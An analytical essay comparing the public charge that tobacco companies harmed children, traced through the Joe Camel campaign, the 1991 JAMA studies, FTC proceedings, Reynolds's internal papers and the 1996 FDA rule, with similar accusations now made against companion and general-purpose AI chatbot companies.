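# Harm to Children as a Charge Against Tobacco and AI Companies, from Joe Camel to Companion Chatbots

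## What it means to accuse an industry of harming children

The child-harm charge is the public accusation that a company knowingly harms children, or recruits them as customers, for profit. American health advocates and state officials made this charge against cigarette makers in the 1990s, and the best-known example was Joe Camel, the cartoon mascot of Camel cigarettes. The tobacco version, the youth-marketing charge, was that companies aimed advertising at people too young to buy cigarettes. Since 2024, parents, prosecutors and legislators have made a similar accusation against AI chatbot companies. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists emotional dependence, delusional spirals and suicide among the harms that journalists and researchers have linked to long use of chatbots.

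Accusing an industry of harming children can lead a court to fine one firm or a legislature to restrict one product. Occasionally the public stops seeing the whole industry as respectable, which is roughly what happened to tobacco.

### Legitimacy and its loss

Researchers who study organizations call that respectability legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines it, in the wording most of them quote, as a general perception or assumption that what an organization does is right and fitting by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. Legitimacy can be pragmatic, when people support an organization because it serves their interests; moral, when they approve of it; or cognitive, when they take it so much for granted that they don't think to question it. A newsagent who stocked cigarettes beside the chocolate in 1955 probably granted the tobacco companies all three kinds.

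*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, sorts organizations into four states. An accepted organization is one that nobody has examined lately. A proper one has been examined and passed, as when a food company passes an inspection. A debated one faces open disagreement about its conduct or values. An illegitimate one is one that society judges should change radically or cease to exist. An organization's state matters in practice because most people and firms will deal only with organizations they regard as legitimate. In the review's example, many people who happily buy state lottery tickets would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds.

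Delegitimization is an industry's slide toward the bottom of that scale, as it stops being accepted as a normal business whose word and interests deserve a hearing. Article 5.3 of the international tobacco treaty commits governments to protecting health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests, and *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* credits it with making it increasingly difficult for the companies to influence tobacco policy directly. A cigarette maker that dislikes a packaging rule is much less likely to get a meeting with the minister than a carmaker that dislikes an emissions rule.

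Regulation and punishment do not have this effect by themselves. If listeria turns up in one company's cheese, the regulator might tighten a storage rule, a court might fine the company, and shoppers might avoid the brand for a year. People would still eat cheese, and officials would still consult dairy producers. An industry can survive even the collapse of a major firm. The Enron scandal destroyed the auditor Arthur Andersen, but companies went on hiring auditors. Regulation may even help an industry that is already under attack, since its members can cite the new rules to present themselves as inspected and proper.

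A distinction that Deephouse and colleagues borrow from Hirsch and Andrews explains the difference. In a performance challenge, critics accuse an organization of doing its job badly. In a value challenge, they dispute whether the job is worth doing, even if the organization does it well. The cheese company faces a performance challenge, because cheese without listeria is fine. Tobacco's opponents could make a value challenge, because a cigarette that works as designed still injures the smoker.

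### Frames

Whether the public hears a performance challenge or a value challenge depends partly on how the issue is framed. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy (Entman, 1993, *Framing*). The aspects a frame omits can matter as much as those it includes.

Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain programme. When the researchers described that programme as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

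A cigarette sale can also be described in two ways. The risk looks like the buyer's own business when the sale is described as an adult buying a legal product, but the buyer's freedom hardly seems relevant when it is described as a company replacing a customer who has died. Tobacco-control campaigners deliberately moved from the first description to the second. *Responding to Food Industry Initiatives to Be "Part of the Solution"* describes their aim as shifting attention from the judgement of individual smokers to the misbehaviour of corporations, and lists advertising to children among the practices they managed to make unacceptable.

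The charge of harming children contains all four parts of Entman's definition of framing. The problem is an injured child, the cause is a company, the moral judgement is that the company traded the child's welfare for money, and the remedy is to stop the company. The charge leaves out the adult who uses the product willingly, perhaps with some benefit. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers, so a run of hostile headlines is weak evidence that an industry has lost legitimacy.

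### The four claims

The charge breaks down into four claims:

1. The victims are minors.
2. The product injures them.
3. The company knew.
4. The company profited.

A hypothetical case shows why an accuser needs all of them. A company sells a sweet, heavily caffeinated drink. Doctors establish that it causes heart trouble in twelve-year-olds, the company notes the danger in a memo, and schoolchildren account for a third of sales.

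If the buyers were adults, the company could answer that they had read the label. If the drink caused no heart trouble, the accuser could call it distasteful to sell to children with cartoons, but could not point to a victim. If there were no memo and the company had learned of the danger from the newspapers, the harm would look like an accident that a recall and some compensation might settle. And if children bought so little of the drink that the company made nothing from them, the accuser would have to explain why it let the harm continue. Carelessness would be a possible explanation, but a much less damning one than profit.

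Knowledge seems to matter most for a firm's reputation, since a firm that knows its product is defective and sells it anyway has made a choice. To extend the charge to the whole industry, an accuser must also show either that rival firms did the same or that the trade depends on young customers. In tobacco, the phrase for that dependence was "replacement smokers", meaning the young people who take the place of smokers who quit or die. Risi and Proctor's *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth* reports a computer analysis of 318 closing arguments from 159 Florida trials, held between 2008 and 2016, in which injured smokers or their families sued cigarette makers. Defence lawyers almost never spoke of "replacement smokers" or "profits". They preferred "smoker", which doesn't imply a seller, to "customer", which plaintiffs' lawyers used almost 20 times as often as they did.

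### The personal-responsibility defence

Companies usually reply that adult customers know the risks and choose them freely. This is the personal-responsibility defence, though the tobacco industry seldom calls it that. *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) found that the industry preferred the phrase "freedom of choice", which it used in public relations to mean the right to smoke and in court to argue that people who chose to smoke were solely responsible for their injuries.

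Risi and Proctor describe mock trials staged in 1983 or 1984 by lawyers from Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defended tobacco companies. The lawyers concluded that the companies would lose if jurors thought about the companies' conduct and win if jurors thought about the smoker's. "The well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff," they wrote. The smoker's family were the best witnesses for the defence, since a wife who had begged her husband to quit was proof that he had known the danger. The approach worked for years. According to a report on the American litigation published by the Norwegian government, the companies won the wave of suits tried in the 1980s, but by 1999 jurors were growing more willing to reject this defence.

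Addiction is the weak point in the free-choice defence, as the industry recognized. In a 1980 document, the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, warned, "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted.'" Plaintiffs' lawyers now quote that line to juries. In the closing arguments that Risi and Proctor studied, plaintiffs' lawyers said "free choice" 450 times and defence lawyers said it 32 times. Defence lawyers typically concede that nicotine is addictive but deny that the particular smoker was addicted.

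The defence that customers chose the product is weaker for minors, because it assumes a customer who may lawfully buy the product and can weigh the risk. A fourteen-year-old smoker meets neither condition, and a company that says "she chose it" is describing an illegal sale. The defence can also fail for adult customers, since a smoker who started at fourteen and was addicted by eighteen may never have made the free adult choice it requires.

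Companies can still shift some of the blame to parents. In one of the Florida trials, a defence lawyer told jurors that the smoker had stolen her first cigarette from her father, and that parents and friends who smoke, rather than television cartoons, lead people to smoke. This is a real retreat from blaming the plaintiff, since it treats the child as innocent, but it still leaves out the company's role.

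### Companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI assistant sold for many tasks, including drafting letters, explaining algebra and writing code. A companion chatbot is an AI system that people build or use for continuing friendship, romance or role-play. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) gives Replika, Character.AI and Nomi as examples, and lists human-like avatars, adjustable personalities and long-term memory among their usual features. The characters, whether ready-made or invented by users, tend to be highly affirming and sycophantic, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

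Assistants and companions overlap in how children use them. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and reported the results in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. About 79% had used an assistant or a companion, but only 8% had ever used a companion. Yet 54% of the users had turned to a chatbot for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes. That category includes asking for advice about physical health, which need not involve companionship, so the narrower answers are better evidence. Of these, 22% had chatted about feelings or challenges in their lives, and 20% had sought advice about mental health or wellbeing. Most of these children must have been talking to ordinary assistants, since so few had tried a companion app.

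Legislators have the same difficulty drawing the line. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers. The definition depends on what the system can do, whatever the company says it is for. Three lawyers, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that this wording might cover ordinary virtual assistants.

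The comparison with cigarettes is also weaker under SB 243 because the law does not bar minors from companion chatbots. It requires operators to tell users that the chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An accuser in California therefore cannot use the simplest answer to the personal-responsibility defence, that the sale was illegal, and has to rely more on a child's inability to judge the risk.

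### Frontier AI risk

Frontier AI risk is the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, through misuse or loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, arise from widespread use. According to the review, some of these harms have already occurred, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

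California law also defines catastrophic risk from frontier models, in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), enacted two weeks before the chatbot law. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

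One teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot falls far outside that definition. Frontier AI risk and the charge of harming children may concern the same company, and even the same model, but they involve different injuries and victims.

### Five questions for every case

The tobacco and chatbot cases differ in product, period and legal setting. Five questions make them comparable.

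1. What showed targeting? Popularity with children is not enough. The evidence has to bear on what the company sought, through its advertising, its product design or its use of data about customers' ages.
2. What showed injury? Population studies and individual histories support different conclusions, and an allegation in a complaint carries less weight than a court's finding.
3. What did internal papers reveal? Memos, research and emails are usually the best evidence of what a company knew and how it expected to profit.
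4. What law or settlement followed? Terms matter more than headlines here, above all who can enforce them and whether the company admitted anything.
5. Was the adult business touched? A company can give up its under-age customers and keep its adult sales, its adult advertising and its access to officials.

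## Joe Camel and the evidence of youth marketing, 1988 to 1997

R.J. Reynolds, the second-largest American cigarette company, first used its cartoon camel on a French poster in 1974. A North Carolina advertising agency brought the character to the United States in 1987 for the Camel brand's 75th anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Joe Camel' Ads Illegally Target Youths, FTC Says*. The full campaign followed in 1988. Old Joe, later Joe Camel, had an oversized nose, dark glasses and a dangling cigarette. Billboards and magazine ads showed him at the beach or in a nightclub, often with attractive friends. The campaign did not use television, where cigarette advertising was already illegal.

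Smokers could also collect coupons called C-notes and exchange them for Joe Camel merchandise. Multinational Monitor (1992) lists items including flip-flops, towels, T-shirts and hats, and notes that some required buying hundreds of packs before the June 1992 deadline.

The industry said that cigarette advertising persuades adult smokers to change brands. "We don't want kids for customers," said Thomas Lauria, a spokesman for the Tobacco Institute.

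### Three studies in one issue of a medical journal

On 11 December 1991 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published an issue devoted to smoking, with three studies of Camel's advertising.

The most famous study, *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years* (Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues, 1991), tested 229 children from ten preschools in Augusta and Atlanta, Georgia. Each child played a matching game with a board that showed 12 products, including a hamburger, a car and a cigarette. The children received 22 logo cards one at a time and put each on the product they thought it matched. Random guessing would have been right about 8% of the time.

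The share of children who matched Old Joe to a cigarette rose from 30.4% among three-year-olds to 91.3% among six-year-olds. Children knew the cigarette logos equally well whether or not anyone smoked at home. Only 10% of the children matched the Surgeon General's health warning to a cigarette, barely better than chance.

Newspapers mostly reported that six-year-olds knew Old Joe as well as they knew Mickey Mouse, whose silhouette was the Disney Channel's logo. The study found roughly that, but it included only 23 six-year-olds. All 23 matched the Disney logo and 21 matched Old Joe, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The gap was much wider among younger children. At age three, 86.1% matched the Disney logo and 30.4% matched Old Joe, according to the rates by age printed in the Deseret News. Across the whole sample, the rates were 91.7% and 51.1%. The comparison has since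 been exaggerated. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society says in its online exhibit *Joe Camel* that more children recognized Joe Camel than Mickey Mouse, which the study did not find at any age.

The second study, *RJR Nabisco's cartoon camel promotes camel cigarettes to children* (1991), by Joseph DiFranza and colleagues, compared high-school students from five regions of the country with adults aged 21 and over from Massachusetts. Among the students, 97.7% had seen Old Joe, compared with 72.2% of the adults. The gap was wider for the brand name, which 93.6% of students and 57.7% of adults could give. The students also found the advertisements more appealing than the adults did.

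DiFranza's team estimated that Camel's share of the under-age cigarette market had risen from 0.5% before the campaign to 32.8%, a share worth $476 million a year in sales. This was the most damaging number in the issue because it concerned cigarettes that children were actually smoking.

The third study came from John Pierce of the University of California, San Diego, with colleagues from the National Cancer Institute and California's health department. According to *Studies Reveal Camel Cigarette Cartoon May Entice Young Children To Smoke* (Flax, 1992), very young teenagers were more likely to recognize Camel advertisements than older teenagers or adults were. An advertiser who wanted only adult smokers would presumably want recognition to be highest among adults.

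### What the studies could not show

The Tobacco Institute replied at once that recognizing an advertisement is different from buying the product. This is a fair point against the preschool study. The same children matched the Chevrolet logo to a car 54.1% of the time, slightly more often than they matched Old Joe to a cigarette, and nobody took that as evidence that General Motors was marketing cars to children. Fischer and colleagues conceded that they could not predict how early exposure would affect later smoking. They answered that the companies' "intentions are irrelevant if advertising affects what children know", and cited earlier research in which children preferred the brands they saw advertised, even for products such as lipstick that they were too young to use.

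Mizerski's *The relationship between cartoon trade character recognition and attitude toward product category* (1995) tested whether familiarity brings liking. It also studied children aged three to six, and it too found high recognition of Joe Camel. For most products, older children knew the characters better and liked the product more. They also knew the cigarette characters better, but they liked cigarettes less. Mizerski warned that the children may have been giving the answers they thought an adult wanted, and a six-year-old has probably learned what adults want to hear about cigarettes. The result still undercuts any simple claim that knowing Joe Camel made small children want to smoke, but it is weak evidence about fourteen-year-olds, who are much closer to the age at which people start.

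The samples were another weakness. Fischer and colleagues chose their preschools to balance the sample by race and social background, but it was a convenience sample that left out children cared for at home, and they acknowledged not knowing how this affected the results. DiFranza and colleagues compared students from five regions with adults from a single state, Massachusetts. If Camel advertised less there than elsewhere, some of the difference between students and adults would be due to where they lived rather than their age. Location is unlikely to explain a difference of 36 percentage points in knowing the brand name, but it makes the size of the age gap uncertain.

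The estimates of Camel's share of young smokers caused the most confusion, because they differ by a factor of ten.

| Period | Whom the figure describes | Camel's share | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1988 | 3,400 junior and senior high-school smokers in seven surveys | under 0.5% | Flax, on DiFranza's study |
| 1979 | Smokers aged 14 to 17, in Reynolds's own data | 2.4% | Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Camel History* |
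| 1987 | Under-age market, according to federal officials | under 3% | Los Angeles Times |
| 1990 to 1991 | Student smokers in five states | 32.8% | Flax, on DiFranza's study |
| 1993 | Teenage smokers, in a federal health survey | 13.3% | Los Angeles Times |
| 1993 | Under-age market, according to federal officials | 13% to 16% | Los Angeles Times |
| 1997 | Teenage smokers, according to Reynolds | 3.1% | Los Angeles Times |

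DiFranza's two figures come from different surveys of different students, so part of the increase may reflect the change of survey. His starting figure looks too low compared with Reynolds's own 2.4%, and his end figure looks too high compared with the federal figures. The end figure could be too high because the five places the researchers chose may not represent the country, or because teenagers who occasionally smoke other people's cigarettes might name a favourite brand without ever buying a pack. Reynolds's 3.1% is hard to reconcile with anything else in the table. It might be a different ratio, such as the share of Camel's sales that went to minors, which would be small even if Camel were popular with them.

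The evidence best supports a roughly fivefold rise in Camel's share of teenage smokers, from between 2% and 3% to about 13%. That is far less than the 65-fold rise in the JAMA study. At a share of 13.3%, the sales estimate also falls, from $476 million to about $193 million. The gain was still very large for an old brand, and in 1993 Camel's share among teenagers was at least double its share among adults.

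Reynolds pressed its objections in the newspapers and in court. In March 1992 its chief executive, James Johnston, told *USA Today* that the preschool study had a sample of 23, which was only the number of six-year-olds in it. That month the company also subpoenaed Fischer's files, including the children's names and telephone numbers. Fischer's account in *Science and Subpoenas* (1996) is bitter and plainly one-sided, but detailed. Two Georgia courts ruled for Fischer. Reynolds then requested the files under the state's open-records law, and Fischer's medical school threatened to suspend him if he withheld them. He resigned in December 1993, and a judge released the records to the company the following July. The children's names stayed confidential, as Fischer later wrote in *Marlboros and Milkshakes*.

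DiFranza's files included a letter to a colleague in which he proposed a project that would yield "a couple of smoking guns to bring to the national media". Reynolds gave the letter to the press as proof of bias, and a Reynolds consultant's accusations led the University of Massachusetts to hold misconduct hearings, which cleared DiFranza. The letter does show that he hoped for a particular answer. Fischer replied that scientists always have opinions and that a study should be judged by whether others can repeat it. The trade magazine *Advertising Age*, which had doubted the JAMA research, commissioned its own study and found in April 1992 that the campaign was highly effective at reaching young people, especially those under 13.

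### Two votes at the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair business practices in the United States. Its five commissioners may issue a complaint only if a majority has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. In December 1991, the heart, lung and cancer associations asked the FTC to act against the Camel advertisements. The Surgeon General, 27 state attorneys general and the FTC's staff supported a further request in March 1992, according to Reason, a magazine that opposed the case.

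The commissioners voted 3–2 in June 1994 to close the investigation. Mary Azcuenaga, Deborah Owen and Roscoe Starek, who made up the majority, wrote in a joint statement that many people would guess that the campaign led more children to smoke, but "the evidence to support that intuition is not there." Nobody disputed that smoking harmed children, and the question was whether the record linked the campaign to increased smoking among them.

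A rise in Camel's share of teenage smokers does not by itself show that Joe Camel led teenagers to start smoking. Suppose a school has 100 smokers, three of whom smoke Camels. If ten Marlboro smokers switch to Camels after Joe Camel arrives, Camel's share rises to 13%, but the school still has 100 smokers. Reynolds could therefore admit that its cartoon was popular with teenagers while denying that it had made anyone start. The company also had a study by Howard Beales, a George Washington University professor and Reynolds consultant, who found no evidence in 1993 that advertising had an important effect on teenagers' decisions to smoke, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Choice Defended Tobacco Ad*.

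In July 1996, Representative Tim Roemer and 65 House colleagues petitioned the commission to reconsider. Senator Frank Lautenberg and six other senators made a similar request in April 1997. On 28 May 1997, the commissioners voted 3–2 to issue a complaint.

The FTC (1997) alleged that the campaign was an unfair practice because it caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that children could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. It addressed brand-switching directly, alleging that many of these children were deciding to start smoking when they decided to smoke Camels. It also alleged that Reynolds knew, or should have known, that a campaign aimed at people choosing their first regular brand would reach minors, since many smokers start before 18. The proposed order would have barred Reynolds from using Joe Camel to advertise to children and required it to pay for anti-smoking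 messages and hand over data on its sales to minors. According to the Minnesota Daily, the cartoon could still have appeared in bars and nightclubs that exclude minors, so the order would have left Camel's business with adults largely untouched.

Azcuenaga and Starek dissented. Azcuenaga, in *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga*, wrote that the new material "does not strengthen the case the Commission rejected in 1994." Starek (1997), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Roscoe B. Starek, III*, agreed that concern for children was no substitute for evidence that the campaign was likely to cause smoking. Starek also raised a practical objection that Azcuenaga did not share: a court was reviewing the Food and Drug Administration's new limits on tobacco advertising, the companies were negotiating with the states, and either might produce the same restrictions at no cost to the FTC.

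Sources disagree about why the FTC changed its position after 1994. The FTC said it had recently acquired evidence of a Reynolds plan to attract the youngest smokers (Education Week, 1997), but Jodie Bernstein, who ran its consumer-protection bureau, declined to describe the new evidence. *FTC votes to send Joe Camel packing* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1997) also attributes the change to company records, while *Reason* attributes it to new personnel.

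The vote counts support *Reason*'s explanation. Owen had left, and the FTC's *1995 Annual Report* lists Robert Pitofsky, Janet Steiger and Christine Varney alongside Azcuenaga and Starek. Two of the three commissioners who voted for the complaint were new, and the two remaining members of the 1994 majority voted against it again. No commissioner who took part in both votes can have switched to supporting the complaint, so it would have failed without the new appointments. The documents may well have persuaded the new commissioners.

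Reynolds withdrew Joe Camel in July 1997, while the case was pending. The FTC welcomed the decision but continued to seek an enforceable order against the campaign's return. The trial went ahead before an administrative law judge. After the FTC's lawyers presented their case, Reynolds asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that they had failed to prove causation.

The judge never ruled on that request. In November 1998 the largest cigarette companies and 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which banned cartoons from tobacco advertising. The FTC's lawyers then moved to drop the case because they had most of what they wanted. Starek's prediction had come true. The FTC's *Order Dismissing Complaint* (1999) ended the case on 26 January 1999 without a decision on the merits and without prejudice, so the commission could sue again. The judge had said in December that he was not convinced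 that proving the link required a definitive, statistically significant study. The commissioners agreed, but they expressed no opinion on whether the evidence in this case was good enough.

The FTC alleged that the Joe Camel campaign broke the law but never ruled on the allegation. The *Joe Camel Collection* at the UCSF Industry Documents Library, a major archive of tobacco papers, incorrectly states that the FTC ruled against the campaign.

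### Youth smoking in the 1990s

If Joe Camel recruited large numbers of children, youth smoking should have risen. In Monitoring the Future, the University of Michigan's annual national survey of high-school seniors, 28.6% of the class of 1989 had smoked in the previous month, as had 29.4% of the class of 1990. The rate dipped to about 28% in 1992, climbed to more than 36% in 1997, and fell below 35% by 1999.

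Survey data on high school seniors offer some support to both sides. Smoking among seniors barely changed in the campaign's first four years, when Camel's share of young smokers seems to have grown fastest, which suggests that teenagers were switching brands. But the seniors of 1997 were about nine years old when the campaign began, and any effect on younger children would appear in a survey of seniors only years later. The smoking rate among seniors peaked in the year Reynolds withdrew the character and then fell.

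Both arguments are hard to support because other things may also have affected teenage smoking. Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro sharply in 1993, which may have mattered to teenagers because they have little money. Marlboro, which advertised with a cowboy, was the brand of 60% of teenage smokers that year, so Camel could account for only part of any change in the total. After 1998, cigarettes became more expensive. The national smoking rate cannot be used to isolate the effect of one brand's mascot from these other changes, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Reynolds had kept its old advertisements.

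Studies that follow individual teenagers over time give better evidence. Pierce (1998) surveyed a representative sample of Californians aged 12 to 17 in 1993 and checked in 1996 whether they had moved closer to smoking. Those who had a favourite cigarette advertisement, or who owned or wanted promotional items, were more likely to have moved closer. According to California Healthline's *Cigarette Marketing*, the researchers estimated that promotion in the mid-1990s would lead 17% of those who turned 17 each year to experiment with cigarettes.

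The survey measured attitudes to advertising first and smoking afterwards, so the result can't be explained by smokers simply noticing cigarette advertisements more. A taste for risk could still explain part of it, if it draws some teenagers both to the advertisements and to smoking. The estimate also covers the whole industry, and experimenting is not the same as becoming a smoker. The survey makes a causal effect of cigarette marketing on teenagers considerably more likely than it had looked in 1994, but it doesn't show how many of them took up smoking because of Joe Camel.

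### *Mangini* and the Reynolds papers

Showing what Reynolds had intended required the company's files, because surveys could measure only what children knew and smoked.

Janet Mangini, a family lawyer in San Francisco, sued Reynolds over the campaign in December 1991. The trial court dismissed the case, ruling that the federal cigarette-labelling law overrode California's. An appeal court disagreed, and in 1994 the California Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit to continue. It quoted with approval the view that targeting minors is "oppressive and unscrupulous", because it draws them into a dangerous addiction when they are too young to make an informed decision about smoking. By that reasoning, a company cannot defend itself by arguing that minors are responsible for their own choice to smoke. The court was deciding only whether Mangini could try to prove her case, and it did not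 find that Reynolds had targeted minors.

Reynolds and its advertising agencies then had to produce several million pages of documents. San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Jose and ten more Californian counties joined the suit in May 1997, with a trial set for December. The parties settled on 5 September, after Reynolds had already ended the campaign. Reynolds paid the cities and counties $10 million, mostly for anti-smoking work aimed at young people. It had spent $43 million advertising Camel in 1993 alone. In the settlement, it acknowledged that the suit was "an early, significant and unique driver" of the controversy that led it to withdraw the cartoon. The term that proved most consequential was the release of Reynolds's confidential papers on youth marketing.

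Representative Henry Waxman made a batch of R.J. Reynolds' internal documents public in January 1998. The next month Mangini's lawyers published a guide, *A Review of R.J. Reynolds' Internal Documents* (Coughlin and Janecek, 1998). It is advocacy, and the lawyers chose the exhibits, but it quotes the originals at length.

In the 1970s, Reynolds executives and researchers wrote bluntly about the company's need for young smokers. Claude Teague, a senior researcher, wrote in 1973 that for the company to survive and prosper "we must get our share of the youth market." In 1974 the vice-president of marketing, C.A. Tucker, told the parent company's board that people aged 14 to 24 "represent tomorrow's cigarette business." He showed them that Marlboro had 33% of that age group and Reynolds's Winston had 14%. A secret ten-year forecast from 1976 described 14-to-18-year-olds as a growing part of the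 smoking population and concluded that Reynolds needed a successful new brand "in this market."

Reynolds also bought survey data on smokers aged 14 to 17, and in 1980 it produced a series of reports with "Teenage Smokers (14-17)" in their titles. That July, Gerald Long, a marketing executive who later became chief executive, told the chairman that the company's share of this group had fallen from 21.3% to 19.9%. Long hoped "planned activities" for the autumn would help correct the trend.

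In 1984 Diane Burrows, a market researcher, explained why the age group mattered so much: "younger adult smokers are the only source of replacement smokers." By her figures, fewer than a third of smokers started after 18, and only 5% started after 24. Most then stayed loyal to their first brand and smoked more as they grew older, so a company that lost 18-year-olds in 1984 would have fewer 40-year-old customers in 2006. This also undermines the industry's claim that its advertising was meant to persuade adults to switch brands. Fischer and colleagues pointed out that only about 10% of smokers changed brands in a year, which seemed too few to justify the $3.27 billion that the industry spent on advertising and promotion in 1988.

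But this evidence has a gap, because the papers that name 14-to-17-year-olds most openly date from the 1970s and 1980, well before Joe Camel reached America. By the time Reynolds was planning the campaign, its staff usually wrote about "younger adult smokers", and Burrows's report repeatedly refers to eighteen-year-olds, who could lawfully buy cigarettes in most states. Coughlin and Janecek argue that "younger adult smokers" was a euphemism. Their best support is a September 1980 memo that told staff to use new terms for young smokers, in speech and in writing, to avoid leaving a "false impression" of the company's intentions. Reynolds blacked out the terms the memo discussed, so the lawyers had to guess at them.

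An appendix to Burrows's 1984 report showed that 69% of smokers had chosen their first regular brand before they turned 18. A campaign to win people who are choosing a first brand is therefore mostly a campaign to win minors, whatever Reynolds called them in its memos.

Weinstein's *Internal Papers Show R.J. Reynolds Targeted Teens* describes a secret 1987 plan for a wide Camel cigarette aimed at "younger adult male smokers", mainly those aged 13 to 24. An August 1988 memo recommended putting outdoor advertisements where young people gathered, such as video arcades, fast-food restaurants and urban basketball courts.

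Reynolds continued to deny that it had ever targeted minors. It said that Waxman had taken the papers out of context and that readers should judge them by the social standards of their time. It also said that the "13" in the 1987 plan was a typing error for "18". A typing error could explain that digit, but not a series of reports on smokers aged 14 to 17. In an earlier press release, the company had conceded that in the 1980s it was worried about its declining share of younger smokers "both over and under the age of 18".

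The papers showed that the company knew who its new customers were and expected to profit from them for decades, two parts of the child-harm charge that had been mostly inference in 1991. They could not settle the question that had divided the FTC, because a company can want teenage customers and still fail to get anyone to start smoking. The papers also made the industry's statements much harder to believe. Johnston had testified to a House subcommittee in April 1994 that "we do not survey anyone under the age of 18." When the papers came out, the Justice Department was already examining whether he had lied.

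## What the youth charge won against tobacco, from the 1996 FDA rule to Juul

David Kessler, a paediatrician who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 1990 to 1997, turned the youth-marketing charge into a medical claim. In a 1995 speech at Columbia University's law school, he called nicotine addiction "a pediatric disease" because nine in ten smokers began as children or teenagers. He said that people think of smoking as an adult problem because adults die of it. Senator Paul Simon, who admired the speech, put it in the Congressional Record as *Dr. David A. Kessler's Speech on Tobacco* (1995).

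The phrase moved attention from the age at which smokers die to the age at which they start, and it gave Kessler an answer to the personal-responsibility defence. Ask smokers when they began, he said, and "chances are you will hear the tale of a child." By his figures, seven in ten young smokers regretted starting, and three in four had tried to quit and failed. One of his witnesses, a 47-year-old, was a weaker example. She said she had made the decision to smoke as a first-year college student nearly thirty years earlier, but most first-year students are 18, which was old enough to buy cigarettes in most states at the time.

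Kessler avoided the dispute over what R.J. Reynolds had intended with Joe Camel. "Intentional or not", he said, the company's programme for young adult smokers had increased sales to children. He also ruled out prohibition, which he thought unworkable with some 40 million addicted smokers. Treating smoking as a childhood disease meant focusing on prevention, so adults who already smoked could go on buying cigarettes, and most of the benefit would come decades later. The industry's secret papers on marketing to teenagers surfaced late in the fight, and Kessler later called them the smoking gun, according to the Harvard Gazette (2001).

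### The 1996 rule and the Supreme Court

For decades the FDA had said it could not regulate cigarettes unless the seller made a health claim for them. Under Kessler it reversed that position, classifying nicotine as a drug and the cigarette as a device for delivering it. It proposed restrictions in August 1995 and issued a final rule a year later, after receiving more than 700,000 comments, a record for the agency.

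The 1996 FDA rule banned sales to anyone under 18 and required shops to check photo ID for buyers under 27. It banned free samples and confined vending machines to adult-only places. It required most print advertisements to use plain black text on white and barred billboards within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. It also barred companies from putting cigarette brands on T-shirts or using them to sponsor concerts and sports.

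About 50 million Americans smoked, three million of them children, according to William Schultz, the FDA's deputy commissioner for policy, in *The FDA's Decision to Regulate Tobacco Products*. The rule was therefore aimed at about 6% of current smokers. The FDA defended this narrow aim by arguing that the only way to reduce addiction and the disease that follows was to stop children from starting. It found that 82% of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before 18.

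Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued. A federal judge in North Carolina upheld the limits on sales but rejected those on advertising, and an appeals court then threw out the whole rule. The Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's decision, five to four, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000).

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned in her majority opinion that if cigarettes were medical devices, the FDA would have to ban them. Under the food and drug law, the agency may leave a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use, which means that the benefit to the patient outweighs the risk. A toxic cancer drug can pass that test, but the FDA had spent hundreds of pages showing that cigarettes could not. Yet Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, all written on the assumption that cigarettes would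 stay on sale. O'Connor concluded that Congress had never meant to give the FDA authority over cigarettes.

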